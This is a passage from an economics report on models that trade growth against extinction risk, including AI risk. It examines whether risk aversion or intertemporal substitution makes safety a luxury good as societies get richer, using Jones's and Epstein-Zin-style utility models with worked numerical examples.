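# Risk aversion or intertemporal substitution: which makes safety a luxury good in models of growth and extinction risk

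## Two meanings of curvature in models of growth and extinction

Economists who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, often weigh it against economic growth. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2011) compares developing new technology to Russian roulette, because nearly every new idea makes people better off but there is a tiny chance that the next one causes mass death. Society must then decide how fast to grow and how much to spend on safety. More recent papers apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence.

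A common result in this literature is that a society becomes more cautious as it grows richer if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. Economists call the speed of this fall the curvature of utility. The models use a single number for it, which represents both dislike of risk and dislike of a standard of living that varies over time. But someone can have one trait without the other, for example by hating gambling but being content to live poorly now and well later. The result therefore doesn't show which trait makes a rich society more cautious.

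### The planner and the price of safety

The models include a social planner, a hypothetical decision-maker who chooses the path of consumption and safety that maximises society's expected welfare. They represent extinction risk with a hazard rate, λ, which is the probability of extinction per unit of time, given survival so far. If λ stays at 0.2% a year, humanity has about an 82% chance of lasting a century and no chance of lasting for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that permanent survival has a positive probability only if the hazard rate, added up over all future time, is finite, which roughly means that the world has to keep getting safer.

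The planner adds up utility over time and weights each date by the chance that anyone will be there to enjoy it. Let S(t) be the probability of surviving to date t, c(t) consumption per person, and r the effective discount rate, meaning the rate at which the planner discounts future utility, net of births and deaths. Welfare is then

W = ∫ e^(−rt) S(t) u(c(t)) dt.

With a constant hazard rate λ, S(t) equals e^(−λt), so extinction risk works exactly like extra impatience. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach the same conclusion in discrete time. They also distinguish extinction from individual deaths, which births can offset within a family line. Because nothing can offset extinction, λ always remains part of the discount rate.

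The function u turns consumption into utility. Jones, Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and Growiec and Prettner all use power utility, which Jones writes with an added constant:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η) / (1−η), with log c as the second term when η = 1.

Here η is the curvature. Jones writes it as γ, but this report uses γ only for risk aversion. The value of one more dollar is c^(−η), so when consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if η is 1 and three quarters if η is 2. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, and it cancels out of any comparison between two lives of the same length.

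To compare safety with consumption, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the most a person would pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Someone who would give up $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying has a VSL of $10 million. Removing a small risk Δ raises expected utility by Δ times U, the utility of the rest of one's life relative to death. Paying x dollars lowers utility by x times u′(c), the utility of the last dollar consumed. At the most a person would pay, the gain equals the loss, so VSL = x/Δ = U/u′(c).

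Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes $10 million as a standard value of a life in American policy. Average consumption in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023, so a life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. Whether wealth makes the planner more cautious depends largely on how that ratio changes as people get richer.

### One number for two traits

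Suppose a single coin flip sets a person's consumption for life, at $100,000 a year for heads and $25,000 a year for tails. The average is $62,500 a year. With η = 1, the person would accept as little as a guaranteed $50,000 a year instead of the flip. With η = 2, they would accept as little as $40,000. Time plays no part in this choice, because consumption is the same every year whichever way the coin lands.

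Now suppose the person faces no risk. They know that they will consume $25,000 a year in the first half of their life and $100,000 a year in the second half. They cannot borrow, and they care equally about both halves. A steady $50,000 a year would be just as good with η = 1, and a steady $40,000 with η = 2, the same amounts as before.

This happens because time-separable utility adds up utility date by date and then takes the expected value. The coin flip and the uneven life therefore both average the same power function. The weights are probabilities in the first case and shares of a lifetime in the second, and all of them happen to be one half.

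Risk aversion is the dislike of gambles, and economists measure it with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) measures how readily people shift consumption between dates when the return to waiting changes. Flynn, Schmidt and Toda (2023), in *Robust comparative statics for the elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, give the conventional definition as the percentage change in consumption growth that follows a 1 percent increase in the rate of return. The inverse of the elasticity, σ, measures aversion to uneven consumption over time.

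If a saver faces no risk, their consumption grows at the difference between the interest rate and the discount rate, divided by σ. With an interest rate of 5% and a discount rate of 1%, that is 2% a year if σ is 2 and 8% a year if σ is one half. Time-separable power utility sets both γ and σ equal to η, so it cannot represent a person whose γ and σ differ.

The asset-pricing paper *Disentangling Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution Through a Reference Level* describes this restriction as neither justified in theory nor supported by data. The evidence Jones reviews in *Life and Growth* shows why the restriction matters here. Research on asset prices and labour supply makes risk aversion above 1 look reasonable, and values above 1.5 are common. Estimates of the substitution elasticity are more divided. The traditional view puts it well below 1, which means σ is above 1, but some studies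 find an elasticity above 1 and hence σ below 1. Flynn and colleagues note that published estimates range from significantly negative to above 1.

If people have a γ of 2 and a σ of two thirds, no single η describes them. A modeller who has to choose one will get a different kind of society depending on which body of evidence they use. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) acknowledge this problem in their model of AI and extinction. They write that their utility function assumes people's willingness to shift consumption over time also governs humanity's willingness to accept existential risk, and they call the area "uncharted territory".

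Growth makes later dates richer than earlier ones, which involves σ, and the chance of extinction makes the whole future uncertain, which involves γ. A planner who trades growth against extinction risk faces both, so intuition does not settle which trait should matter.

### Separating the two with recursive preferences

Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, developed a class of preferences that separates the two traits, and the economist Philippe Weil developed the same form at about the same time. These preferences are recursive, meaning that the value of life from today onwards is calculated from present consumption and a risk-adjusted value of the future. In the standard version, known as Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, this calculation has two steps if we ignore death.

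The planner starts with the possible values of life from tomorrow onwards, Vₜ₊₁, and replaces them with the single certain value that would be equally good. This is the certainty equivalent, m, and it uses only γ:

mₜ = ( Eₜ[ Vₜ₊₁^(1−γ) ] )^(1/(1−γ)).

The planner then combines that value with today's consumption. The formula for this step, the time aggregator, uses only σ and a discount factor β, a number slightly below 1:

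Vₜ = [ (1−β) cₜ^(1−σ) + β mₜ^(1−σ) ]^(1/(1−σ)).

When γ or σ equals 1, the corresponding power average becomes a geometric average. V is measured in units of consumption and equals a life's constant-equivalent consumption, the steady level that would be just as good. For example, a life with steady consumption of $50,000 has a V of $50,000.

Time-separable utility is the special case in which σ and γ are equal. Set both to η and raise the second equation to the power 1−η. The exponents inside and outside the certainty equivalent cancel, which leaves

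Vₜ^(1−η) = (1−β) cₜ^(1−η) + β Eₜ[ Vₜ₊₁^(1−η) ].

Substituting the same equation for Vₜ₊₁, then for Vₜ₊₂ and so on, turns the right-hand side into an expected discounted sum of c^(1−η). This sum is power utility again, up to a constant and a scale factor. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) gives the same special case in different notation.

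With the parameters separated, the coin flip and the uneven life no longer have to be worth the same:

| Preferences | Coin flip over a steady life | Certain life, poor then rich |
|---|---|---|
| σ = γ = 0.5 | $56,250 | $56,250 |
| σ = γ = 2 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| σ = 0.5, γ = 2 | $40,000 | $56,250 |
| σ = 2, γ = 0.5 | $56,250 | $40,000 |

The separation also changes how people value lasting risks. Under time-separable utility, a single flip that sets the amount for life is worth the same as a fresh flip every year between the same two amounts, because each year taken alone offers the same odds. With σ = 1, γ = 2 and β = 0.98, however, the single flip is worth $40,000, while the yearly flips are worth about $49,800 because good and bad years largely even out. Extinction is more like the single flip, because it determines the outcome at every later date at once.

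The yearly flips also show that γ alone does not determine how much a person dislikes a risk spread over many dates. *Disentangling Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution Through a Reference Level* therefore cautions against interpreting the risk parameter without considering the substitution elasticity.

People whose γ exceeds their σ also prefer to learn early how an uncertain life will turn out, even if knowing wouldn't change any of their decisions. They prefer to learn late if σ is larger. Kubler and colleagues cite a calculation by Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki in which one well-known finance model implies that people would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to learn early. Many economists find this implausible.

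Climate economics already separates the two parameters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports Crost and Traeger's finding that the separation changes the optimal carbon tax only when the model contains risk, but that the change can then be large. Risk is necessary because without it the certainty equivalent in the recursion equals tomorrow's value, and γ disappears. No published model of growth and extinction appears to have solved the separated case.

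### What it means for safety to be a luxury

Safety is a luxury good if willingness to pay for a given cut in risk rises more than in proportion to consumption, so that the ratio of VSL to consumption rises as people get richer. Suppose average consumption doubles from $56,000 to $112,000 a year. If the VSL also doubles, from $10 million to $20 million, it still equals about 180 years of consumption, and safety is not a luxury. If the VSL instead rises to $40 million, it equals about 360 years of consumption, and safety is a luxury.

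Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast extinction with the disasters studied in an earlier literature, which amount to a proportional cut in consumption. A society would sacrifice the same share of its consumption to avoid losing, say, a tenth of it, no matter how rich the society is. Extinction also takes away whatever makes being alive better than being dead, and that loss need not grow in step with consumption.

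A society for which safety is a luxury may still devote a smaller share of its spending to safety as it grows richer, because that share also depends on how much danger remains. In Jones's 2025 model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the percentage fall in risk from 1 percent more safety spending, multiplied by the risk itself and by the value of future life relative to consumption. His cautious starting values of 0.01, 1% and 180 give a ratio of 1.8%. If greater wealth doubled the relative value of future life to 360 while earlier safety work had cut the risk to 0.4%, the ratio would fall to 1.44%.

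*Life and Growth* contains a long-run version of this race. Let ε be the percentage fall in the avoidable death rate when life-saving goods per person rise by 1 percent. Jones finds that workers and scientists move steadily into life-saving work only if η exceeds 1 + ε. He estimates that ε is at most about 0.29 by attributing the whole fall in American mortality between 1960 and 2007 to health spending, so a curvature above roughly 1.3 would be enough. If η is between 1 and 1 + ε, the share of workers and scientists in life-saving work shrinks towards zero even though life becomes more valuable relative to consumption.

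The condition for slower growth is different. In that same model, optimal consumption growth falls below the feasible rate only when η exceeds 1 + ε. In a simpler model by Jones, where growth itself raises mortality, growth eventually stops if η is 1 or more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same effect of wealth. In their main model with policy, technology advances on its own and a planner gives up consumption to reduce the hazard. Faster progress brings forward the time when people are rich enough to buy a great deal of safety, so it can lower the total risk. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

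Acceptable risk, p*, is the largest one-time probability of extinction that a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. When both the gain and the risk are small, p* is approximately the dollar value of the gain divided by the VSL. A gain worth 1.8 years of consumption justifies a risk of 1% when a life is worth 180 years of consumption, and a risk of 0.5% when a life is worth 360. So p* falls with wealth if safety is a luxury and the gain stays the same in proportion to consumption. But the gain may be proportionally larger in a richer society. If it were worth 5.4 years of consumption, p* would be 1.5% even when a life is worth 360. The gain may also include more than consumption. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) finds a much higher acceptable risk when AI also lengthens lives.

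## Why safety becomes a luxury under time-separable utility

Safety is a luxury when the value of life rises faster than consumption. Jones's utility function is simple enough that a short calculation shows when this happens, and the calculation is easiest for a single year of life.

### The value of a year of life

A year of life with consumption c gives utility u(c), and death gives zero. As with the VSL, dividing u(c) by u′(c) turns the value of the year into dollars. Dividing again by c expresses it in years of consumption. Jones calls the result v(c):

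v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) c).

If a person expects L more years at constant consumption, their VSL is L × v(c) × c. For a given L, the ratio of VSL to consumption therefore rises exactly when v(c) rises.

With power utility, u′(c) is c^(−η), so u′(c)c is c^(1−η). Dividing ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η) by that gives

v(c) = ū c^(η−1) − 1/(η−1) when η is not 1, and

v(c) = ū + log c when η = 1.

Jones estimates v by dividing a VSL of $10 million for a 40-year-old by 40 remaining years, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. He takes consumption to be about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. He then measures consumption in units of today's American average and picks ū so that v(1) = 6 for every η, which requires ū = 6 for log utility, 7 for η = 2 and 6.5 for η = 3.

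Every society in the table below starts with a year of life worth six years of consumption. What η changes is how that value responds to wealth:

| η | v today | v if consumption doubles | v if consumption rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 69 |
| 3 | 6 | 25.5 | 649.5 |

The reason lies in the denominator of v, u′(c)c, which measures how much utility a person gets from a given percentage rise in consumption, say 1%. With log utility, 1% more consumption adds the same utility for a rich person as for a poor one. But a year of life gives the rich person more utility, because they consume more in it, so v rises slowly, by about 0.7 for each doubling of consumption. With η above 1, a 1% rise adds less utility the richer the person is, while a year of life keeps getting better, so v climbs quickly. With η below 1, a 1% rise adds more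 utility as people get richer. In the long run, this gain grows as fast as the utility of a year of life, so v approaches 1/(1−η), which is 2 in the first row.

Jones often explains the fast rise by noting that utility is bounded when η is above 1. The term c^(1−η)/(1−η) is then negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility rises towards a ceiling of ū. In the units used here, today's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7 if η is 2, so even infinite consumption would make a year of life only one sixth better. If η is 3, it would make it one twelfth better.

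The same negative term makes ū necessary. Without ū, every life would have negative utility when η is above 1, and people would prefer to be dead.

A ceiling on utility is enough to make v rise in the long run, but it isn't necessary. Log utility has no ceiling, although it grows so slowly that consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to double utility from today's 6 to 12. Safety is still a luxury with log utility because a given percentage gain in consumption becomes less valuable relative to a year of life as people get richer.

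Even when η is slightly below 1, v can rise with consumption, but only up to a limit. Differentiating v shows that a 1% rise in consumption raises v by about η − 1 + 1/v percent. If v is 6 today, it rises with consumption as long as η is above roughly 0.83. With η = 0.9, for example, v rises from 6 but never passes 10. For v to keep rising without limit, η must be at least 1.

### Health spending

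The idea that safety is a luxury began as an explanation of health spending. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) asked whether it could be rational for the United States to spend a growing share of its resources on health. That share had roughly tripled since 1950.

In their basic model, a person has income y and divides it between consumption c and health spending h. Health spending determines life expectancy, f(h). Lifetime utility is the number of years the person expects to live times the utility of each year, f(h)u(c). At the best division, the last dollar does as much good in either use, so f′(h)u(c) = f(h)u′(c). Rearranging gives

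h/c = e × v(c),

where e is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. Suppose v is 6 and e is 0.03. Health spending should then equal 18% of consumption, or about 15% of income. If growth doubles v to 12 and e stays the same, the best share of income rises to about 26%.

The constant ū makes this possible. Hall and Jones note that many earlier papers on the value of longevity left it out and therefore had to keep η between 0 and 1. Without the constant, v equals 1/(1−η) at every level of wealth, so those papers ruled out the luxury effect by assumption.

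Even if v rises, the health share may not, because e may fall. Hall and Jones estimate how strongly health spending reduces deaths from causes other than accidents and homicides. In the age groups that gained most, the very young and the middle-aged, 1% more spending improves their measure of health by 0.25% to 0.40%. In the oldest group, the improvement is only 0.04%. The returns to health spending therefore diminish as people live longer. When Hall and Jones simulate the optimal health share, it rises over time for η of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 but drifts down for η = 1.01. With near-log utility, v rises too slowly to offset the weakening effect of medicine.

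Hall and Jones show that the result still holds when extra years of life matter less and less. In the basic model, lifetime utility is proportional to the length of life, so the hundredth year is as good as the fiftieth. If lifetime utility instead rises with a power of life expectancy, even a small one, the formula for h/c gains only a constant factor. The share still rises when v rises faster than e falls.

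### When growth should slow or stop

If growth itself is dangerous, people have a reason to want the economy to grow more slowly, which they don't have when they are only buying health care. Jones considers this case in *Life and Growth* (2016).

In the 2013 draft, Jones reduces the Russian-roulette idea to a single choice. Each generation consists of one person who lives for one period and decides whether to do research. Research succeeds with probability 1 − π and raises consumption by a proportion g. It fails with probability π and kills the person. The person does research if

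(1 − π) u(c(1+g)) > u(c).

For small gains, this condition is approximately g > v(c) × π/(1−π). The gain g and the risk π are constant in this model, so the decision can change only if v(c) changes.

If η is below 1 and ū is zero, the exact condition is (1−π)(1+g)^(1−η) > 1. Consumption does not appear in it, so every generation makes the same choice and a society that starts doing research never stops. With log utility, the condition becomes (1−π) log(1+g) > π(ū + log c), which must eventually fail as c grows. If η is above 1, solving for the point of indifference gives the consumption level at which research ends:

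c* = { [1 − (1−π)(1+g)^(1−η)] / [(η−1) π ū] }^(1/(η−1)).

The log case and the bounded case both end in stagnation, but the log case takes far longer to get there. Suppose research raises consumption by 50% per generation with a 1% chance of disaster, and v starts at 6. With η = 2, research ends when consumption reaches about 4.9 times today's level, which takes four generations. With η = 3, it ends at about twice today's level. With log utility, research continues for 85 generations, until consumption is more than 600 trillion times higher. By then, the chance that at least one disaster has happened is about 57%. A planner with log utility becomes more cautious as wealth grows, but too slowly to matter on any timescale people plan for.

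In the 2011 version of the paper, Jones lets society choose its growth rate freely. Each person lives for up to two periods, and faster growth raises the chance of dying before the second. If the mortality rate is μ times the growth rate g, the best choice satisfies (1+g) v(c) = 1/μ, where c is consumption in the second period, so g has to fall as v rises. With μ = 0.1, η = 2 and v starting at 6, the first generation chooses growth of 27% and the next chooses 12%. Consumption levels off at 57% above its starting point, where v reaches 10.

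Growth does not stop completely, however, if mortality rises with the growth rate raised to a power greater than 1, a case Jones also considers. Very slow growth then adds almost no risk, so growth slows towards zero but never reaches it, and consumption increases without limit.

Jones allows two readings of the death rate in this model. People may die independently of one another, in which case faster growth shortens the average life, or the rate may be an existential risk that kills everyone at once. Under the second reading, a society with η below 1 grows exponentially until it destroys itself, which eventually happens with probability one. A society with η of at least 1 slows its growth, and if it survives until growth stops, it lasts forever.

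Both models leave out research that saves lives. When Jones adds it, consumption growth slows only if η exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is the percentage by which the death rate falls when life-saving goods increase by 1%. The best ratio of safety workers to consumption workers equals ε times the death rate times the value of life relative to consumption. The death rate falls as life becomes more valuable, which raises the threshold for η above 1.

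Even above that threshold, consumption growth does not stop. Let κ be the ratio of the feasible growth rate to the rate of population growth, which drives the supply of ideas in the model. In the long run, with η above 1 + ε, consumption grows at a fraction of its feasible rate equal to

[1 + ε(1+κ)] / [1 + (η−1)(1+κ)].

With ε = 0.25, κ = 1 and η = 2, this fraction is one half, so an economy that could raise consumption by 2% a year should raise it by 1%. The fraction ranges from 0.33 to 0.79 across the values Jones considers plausible, and averages 0.56.

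Consumption keeps growing because the death rate in this model depends on the level of life-saving technology, while in the Russian-roulette model it depends on growth. If consumption stopped growing, the value of life relative to consumption would stop rising. The death rate would keep falling, and it would soon make sense to move people back into producing consumption goods.

In the 2013 draft, Jones shows that GDP per person still grows at the full feasible rate in the long run, because life-saving goods count as output and come to dominate it. When η is above 1 + ε, the model therefore recommends changing what the economy produces. It does not support shrinking the economy or doing less research overall. If η is exactly 1 + ε, both sectors grow at the same rate and neither ends up employing everyone.

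These models cover ordinary dangers and, in the simplest versions, extinction. Jones's next paper on the subject is about one dangerous technology.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption at a rate g for as long as society uses it and causes extinction at a rate δ per year of use. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level and the chance of survival is e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors consume the same amount for ever. Choosing T to maximise e^(−δT) u(c) gives a simple rule. Society should run the AI until

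v(c) = g/δ.

One more year of use loses a fraction δ of the future, where each year is worth v, and raises consumption in each of those years by a fraction g. The length of the future and the number of people in it cancel out because they scale the loss and the gain equally.

Jones sets g at 10% a year, a deliberately generous assumption, and δ at 1%. Society then runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility, the logarithm of consumption must rise by 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold. With η = 2, 7c − 1 must equal 10, so consumption must grow by only 57%.

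| η | Final consumption (today = 1) | Years of AI use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

A planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a world 55 times richer. A planner with η = 2 faces the same AI and the same value of life today but stops using the AI after less than five years.

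If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v of 6, so society should not use the AI at all. This holds for every η in the table, since Jones adjusts ū to give each planner the same v today, which means η doesn't affect whether to start. Any yearly risk above about 1.7% rules out the AI for all of them. η determines how fast the planner's caution grows after that, so it matters most when the possible gains are large.

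Whether to start depends instead on the starting value of life, which economists don't know precisely. If consumption is $56,000, the American average for 2023, a life-year worth $250,000 makes v about 4.5. An AI with a yearly risk of 2% then passes the test. By the same rule, a planner with log utility would run it for about five years and accept a total risk of nearly 10%, while one with η = 2 would run it for less than a year and accept just under 2%. Jones describes his own values for δ as "completely made up" and uses them to show how the answer changes.

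The rule also implies that rich and poor people will disagree about AI even if they share the same η and the same beliefs about the danger. With η = 2, someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5, and someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13. If g/δ is 5, the poorer person wants to use the AI and the richer person does not.

### A single gamble on faster growth

In Jones's other AI model, growth arrives over time rather than all at once. Society makes a single decision about whether to adopt the AI. If it does, everyone dies immediately with some probability, and otherwise consumption grows faster for ever. The acceptable risk, p*, is the highest probability of extinction at which society should still adopt the AI.

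The equations and cutoffs that follow are from the 2023 working paper, where the planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date. Jones revised this model before *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) appeared in a journal. His revision notes, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, describe the April 2024 version as explicitly utilitarian in lifetime utility, meaning that the planner adds up the utilities of whole lives. The notes list no change to the simple model.

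If consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g, welfare per person alive today is

U(g) = ū/r − 1 / [(η−1)(r + (η−1)g)].

Lifetime utility U is what life would be worth at the ceiling of utility, minus a shortfall that is smaller when growth is faster. Acceptable risk is p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

Jones again starts with v = 6. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. The effective discount rate r is also 2%, including 1% from ordinary mortality. With η = 2, welfare is 325 without AI, 341.7 if AI raises growth to 10%, and 350 if AI makes consumption infinite immediately, which Jones calls a singularity. The acceptable risk is therefore 4.9% for 10% growth and 7.1% for infinite consumption.

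| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The top row uses η = 1.01 to approximate log utility. The approximation is close for 10% growth, where exact log utility gives about 36%, but the two differ qualitatively for infinite consumption. When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. At η = 1.01 utility is bounded, but the bound of 106 is far above today's utility of 6. Jones finds the willingness to accept any risk unappealing and takes it as a reason to favour values of η above 1.

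When η is 2, the gain from infinite consumption would justify a one-in-seven (14%) risk of extinction if consumption would otherwise never grow again. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, just more slowly. AI adds only the other half, which lowers the acceptable risk to 7.1%. When η is 3, the total gain is smaller, and ordinary growth delivers two thirds of it.

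Stanford GSB Insights (2024) quotes Jones as saying that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly right if η is 2 or 3. At η = 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% provides two thirds of the gain from infinite consumption. It is wrong for near-log utility, where the acceptable risk rises from 35% for 10% growth to 93% for a singularity.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much weight the planner gives to the distant future. When η is above 1, p* falls towards zero as r does, even if the reward is infinite consumption. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility, and a patient planner doesn't mind waiting, but extinction would destroy a future that has almost infinite weight.

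### When AI also lengthens lives

In the two right-hand columns of the table, AI cuts ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. At η = 2, this raises the acceptable risk for 10% growth from 4.9% to 29%.

Jones's explanation is that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as existential risk. Extra consumption adds less utility as a person gets richer, but extra years of life do not have these diminishing returns, so someone already rich gains much more from living longer than from becoming richer. To that person, dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are the same loss, so a lower chance of one can offset a higher chance of the other.

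Halving mortality lowers the discount rate r from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% risk of losing everything, whatever the value of η. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the acceptable risk at η = 2 would be about 26%, so nearly all of the 29% comes from longer lives. Raising η from 2 to 3 barely changes the result because higher curvature makes a planner more cautious about risking extinction for consumption but does little to reduce the risk they would accept for longer lives.

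The high figures depend on how the planner counts people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality means a permanently faster-growing population, and the planner values the additional people. He shows a similar result for a simpler world where the same number of people are born each year. If AI doubled every lifespan there, the population would eventually double too, and a utilitarian who did not discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. The planner also treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and they would accept less risk.

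A patient planner accepts more risk when AI could lengthen lives. In the working paper, Jones lowers the discount rate until r is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The acceptable risk for infinite consumption and halved mortality is then about 91%, even when η is 3, because the future with AI counts for roughly eleven times as much as the future without it. In the 2024 version, he instead lowers the planner's discount rate and holds constant the rate at which individuals discount their own lives.

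### Two names for the same parameter

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones calls η the coefficient of risk aversion and concludes that very risk-averse people would be much less willing to gamble on AI. Risk aversion is a natural way to describe a choice between safety and a chance of extinction.

Hall and Jones use the same utility function but describe it differently. They point out that the same constant represents risk aversion in finance and intertemporal substitution in macroeconomics. In their conclusion, they say that when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is well below one, the value of extra consumption falls fast enough for the health share to rise. On that account, rich people spend more on safety because they gain more from spreading consumption over additional years than from consuming more in the years they already have.

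Under time-separable utility, η sets both risk aversion and willingness to substitute consumption over time. When η rises from 1.01 to 2, the acceptable extinction risk for 10% growth falls from 35% to 4.9%, so either trait could be responsible for the fall.

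## How recursive preferences represent death

The recursion described earlier separates risk aversion from intertemporal substitution, but it leaves out death. Time-separable models represent death through the constant ū. Economists who use recursive preferences have represented it in several incompatible ways, and the choice among them can determine whether safety is a luxury good regardless of the values of γ and σ.

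### Adding survival to the recursion

Suppose a person survives to the next period with probability π. If they survive, the rest of their life is worth V′. If they die, the outcome is worth d, in the same units of steady consumption. The certainty equivalent of the future is then

m = [ π V′^(1−γ) + (1−π) d^(1−γ) ]^(1/(1−γ)).

The time aggregator stays the same:

V = [ (1−β) c^(1−σ) + β m^(1−σ) ]^(1/(1−σ)).

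The new term d is death-equivalent consumption, the steady consumption level at which living is no better than death. Someone who consumed d every year would have V = d whatever their chance of survival, so they would pay nothing to be safer. In an extinction model, V′ is the value of humanity's future, and the planner would not mind losing that future if V′ equalled d. *Collectivised Post-Retirement Investment* (Armstrong and Buescu, 2019) uses the same idea to study pensions and calls it the "adequacy level".

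When σ and γ are equal, d does the same job as Jones's constant. Setting both to η gives the time-separable form as before, now with a term for death:

V^(1−η) = (1−β) c^(1−η) + β [ π V′^(1−η) + (1−π) d^(1−η) ].

Now subtract d^(1−η) from both sides, divide by 1−η, and write W for (V^(1−η) − d^(1−η))/(1−η). The result is

W = (1−β) u(c) + βπ W′, with u(c) = d^(1−η)/(η−1) + c^(1−η)/(1−η).

This is expected discounted utility with the utility of death set to zero. Here u is Jones's utility function with ū = d^(1−η)/(η−1), or ū = −log d for log utility.

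Jones's values of ū therefore imply dollar values of d. With η = 2, his ū of 7 makes d one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year if the average is $40,000. With η = 3, d is about $11,000, and with log utility it is about $100. No value of d works when η is below 1 and ū is positive, because a person with these preferences would prefer even a life with no consumption to death.

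Under time-separable utility, d matters only to people who can change their chance of survival. For everyone else, as Armstrong and Buescu point out, it adds a constant that no choice can affect. Once γ and σ differ, d also affects saving. Compare the value of slightly more next period with the value of slightly more consumption today:

(∂V/∂V′) / (∂V/∂c) = [βπ/(1−β)] × c^σ m^(γ−σ) V′^(−γ).

The factor m^(γ−σ) contains d, and it disappears only if γ equals σ. A lower d makes death worse and reduces m, which weakens the motive to save if γ is larger than σ. People then spend more while young so that they would lose less by dying early. Economists therefore cannot choose d for convenience, whereas in a time-separable model they can set the utility of death to zero.

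### Leaving out the death term

Many economists have nonetheless picked d for convenience. Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance*, describe how research on household saving usually sets γ above 1 and drops the term (1−π)d^(1−γ). This leaves

m = π^(1/(1−γ)) V′,

which makes V proportional to consumption and the model much easier to solve. But when γ is above 1, d^(1−γ) is zero only if d is infinite. Dropping the term therefore means that death is better than any life, however rich.

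To see the consequence, differentiate V with respect to the chance of survival, keeping d for now:

∂V/∂π = β V^σ m^(γ−σ) × [ V′^(1−γ) − d^(1−γ) ] / (1−γ).

Everything before the multiplication sign is positive. The part after it is positive when V′ is above d and negative when V′ is below d, whatever the value of γ. The full recursion therefore correctly implies that people want to survive if their future is better than death. Without the death term, that part becomes V′^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which is negative for every γ above 1, so a better chance of survival makes people worse off.

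This problem can be easy to miss in household-finance models because the people in them cannot change their mortality, but it still distorts the results. In a two-period model, Bommier and colleagues find that more risk-averse people save less if a long life is a good outcome and more if it is a bad one. Risk aversion makes people prepare for the worse outcome, so a model has to represent correctly which outcome is worse.

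A planner who trades growth against extinction does choose the risk, so the same shortcut would make the planner willing to give up consumption to increase the danger. With γ = 2, m equals V′/π, so a one-time 10% chance of extinction raises m by 11%, which is as good as 11% more consumption at every later date. The error compounds if the danger continues. With γ = 2, σ = 0.5, β = 0.98 and constant consumption, a permanent extinction hazard of 1% a year is as good as a 76% rise in consumption, and a hazard of 4% a year is infinitely good.

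None of these parameter values is unusual, so a modeller could easily produce this planner by borrowing a standard recursion from finance.

### Making death worth zero

Researchers who study the value of life need models in which people want to survive. Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2013) and Juan Carlos Córdoba and Marla Ripoll set d to zero and γ below 1. The death term again disappears, because zero raised to a positive power is zero, and the formula for m is the same as in household finance. But 1/(1−γ) is now positive, so danger lowers m. If γ is 0.5, for example, m is π²V′, and a 10% risk of death reduces the value of the future by 19%.

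This approach works only if γ is below 1. Otherwise, with d at zero, d^(1−γ) would be infinite, and the slightest risk of death would reduce m to zero. Armstrong and Buescu criticise both conventions because the modeller has to assume that death is better than any income if γ is above 1, and worse than any income if γ is below 1. They consider both assumptions extreme and see no reason why an attitude to financial risk should decide between them.

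Setting d to zero also removes the effect of wealth on the value of life. The VSL is ∂V/∂π divided by ∂V/∂c, the value of a little more consumption today. With d = 0,

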